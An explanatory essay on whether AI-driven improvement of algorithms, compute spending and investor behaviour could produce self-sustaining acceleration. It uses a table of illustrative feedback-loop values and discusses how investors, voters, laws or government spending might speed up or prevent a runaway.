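C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't change C, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. Then doubling T to 20 raises C to 400. If AI worked this way, researchers could produce much better algorithms without raising capability, and investors who refused to pay for more chips would prevent a technological singularity.

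The extreme case may exaggerate the problem. Researchers had good reason to develop algorithms for large machines because they expected larger machines every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that made better use of the chips they already had.

The economic loops are also slow, because companies have to sell a service, raise money and build a data centre before the next round can start. Burtsev shows that, however much people spend, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each round. If that number is 1.1 and each round takes two years, the gain grows by at most 10 per cent every two years. An economy could therefore pass the threshold long before anyone noticed, and governments would have several election cycles to react.

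### Progress that stays in the laboratory

All the economic channels require AI to get better at work that people will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI can practise narrow tasks efficiently because computers can check the results within minutes, whereas a business plan or a new constitution is slow to test.

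If only narrow capabilities accelerated, the first term of the equation could exceed 1 while y stayed close to zero. Algorithms would improve extremely fast, but most people's work would hardly change. This would be a technological singularity without a social one. Society would also contribute little to the acceleration, because better AI would bring in little extra revenue to spend on chips.

Investors could still pay for the chips if they took narrow progress as a sign that broad progress was coming. A laboratory with spectacular results in programming could raise a lot of money on that expectation. Investors would then be financing broad progress before it arrived, and would eventually stop if it didn't come.

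Narrow progress may run out too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, let AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but after a few thousand dollars' worth of work, further spending achieved almost nothing. Human researchers cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run in summer 2026, so later models may do better. If this pattern holds generally, an investment boom that mainly paid for more agents would quickly exhaust the easy improvements.

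### Which social changes would affect the outcome?

The effect of a social upheaval depends partly on the core loop. This table compares a core loop of 0.6 with one of 1.1, again with invented economic terms of 0.2 and 0.1. A total above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration.

| Social change | Core loop 0.6 | Core loop 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Firms adopt existing AI in a single burst | 0.9 | 1.4 |
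| Investors respond half as strongly again | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| Investors stop responding to AI's progress | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| A law halves AI's contribution to research | 0.6 | 0.85 |

With the weaker core loop, only the investment boom triggers a runaway. The boom would have to last until AI's real contribution to output replaced investors' optimism, or the total would fall back below 1. More sharing between laboratories could have the same effect without a boom.

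Many social upheavals would barely change the course of AI development. If millions of people lost their jobs to existing AI within a year, the total would stay at 0.9 unless the upheaval also changed how research worked or who paid for it. Companies might spend the extra profits on more chips, but that would only bring forward some advances that were coming anyway.

Prevention depends even more on the core loop. If its value is 0.6, investors can prevent a runaway by losing interest, and voters can prevent one by stopping the construction of data centres. If it is 1.1, progress can keep accelerating on existing chips after new investment stops, as long as somebody pays to run them. A law to prevent a runaway would then have to limit how much AI contributes to research inside laboratories, which is harder to enforce than a construction ban because construction is visible to the public.

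Fear of superhuman AI could also speed up its development. A government that expected a rival to build it first might pay for chips whether or not they earned a profit, as the United States paid for the Manhattan Project. Governments can spend on a scale that private investors rarely match. At the peak of the Second World War, the American government spent around 40 per cent of the country's output on the war. Such spending has a limit, but it could continue for years after private investors had pulled out.
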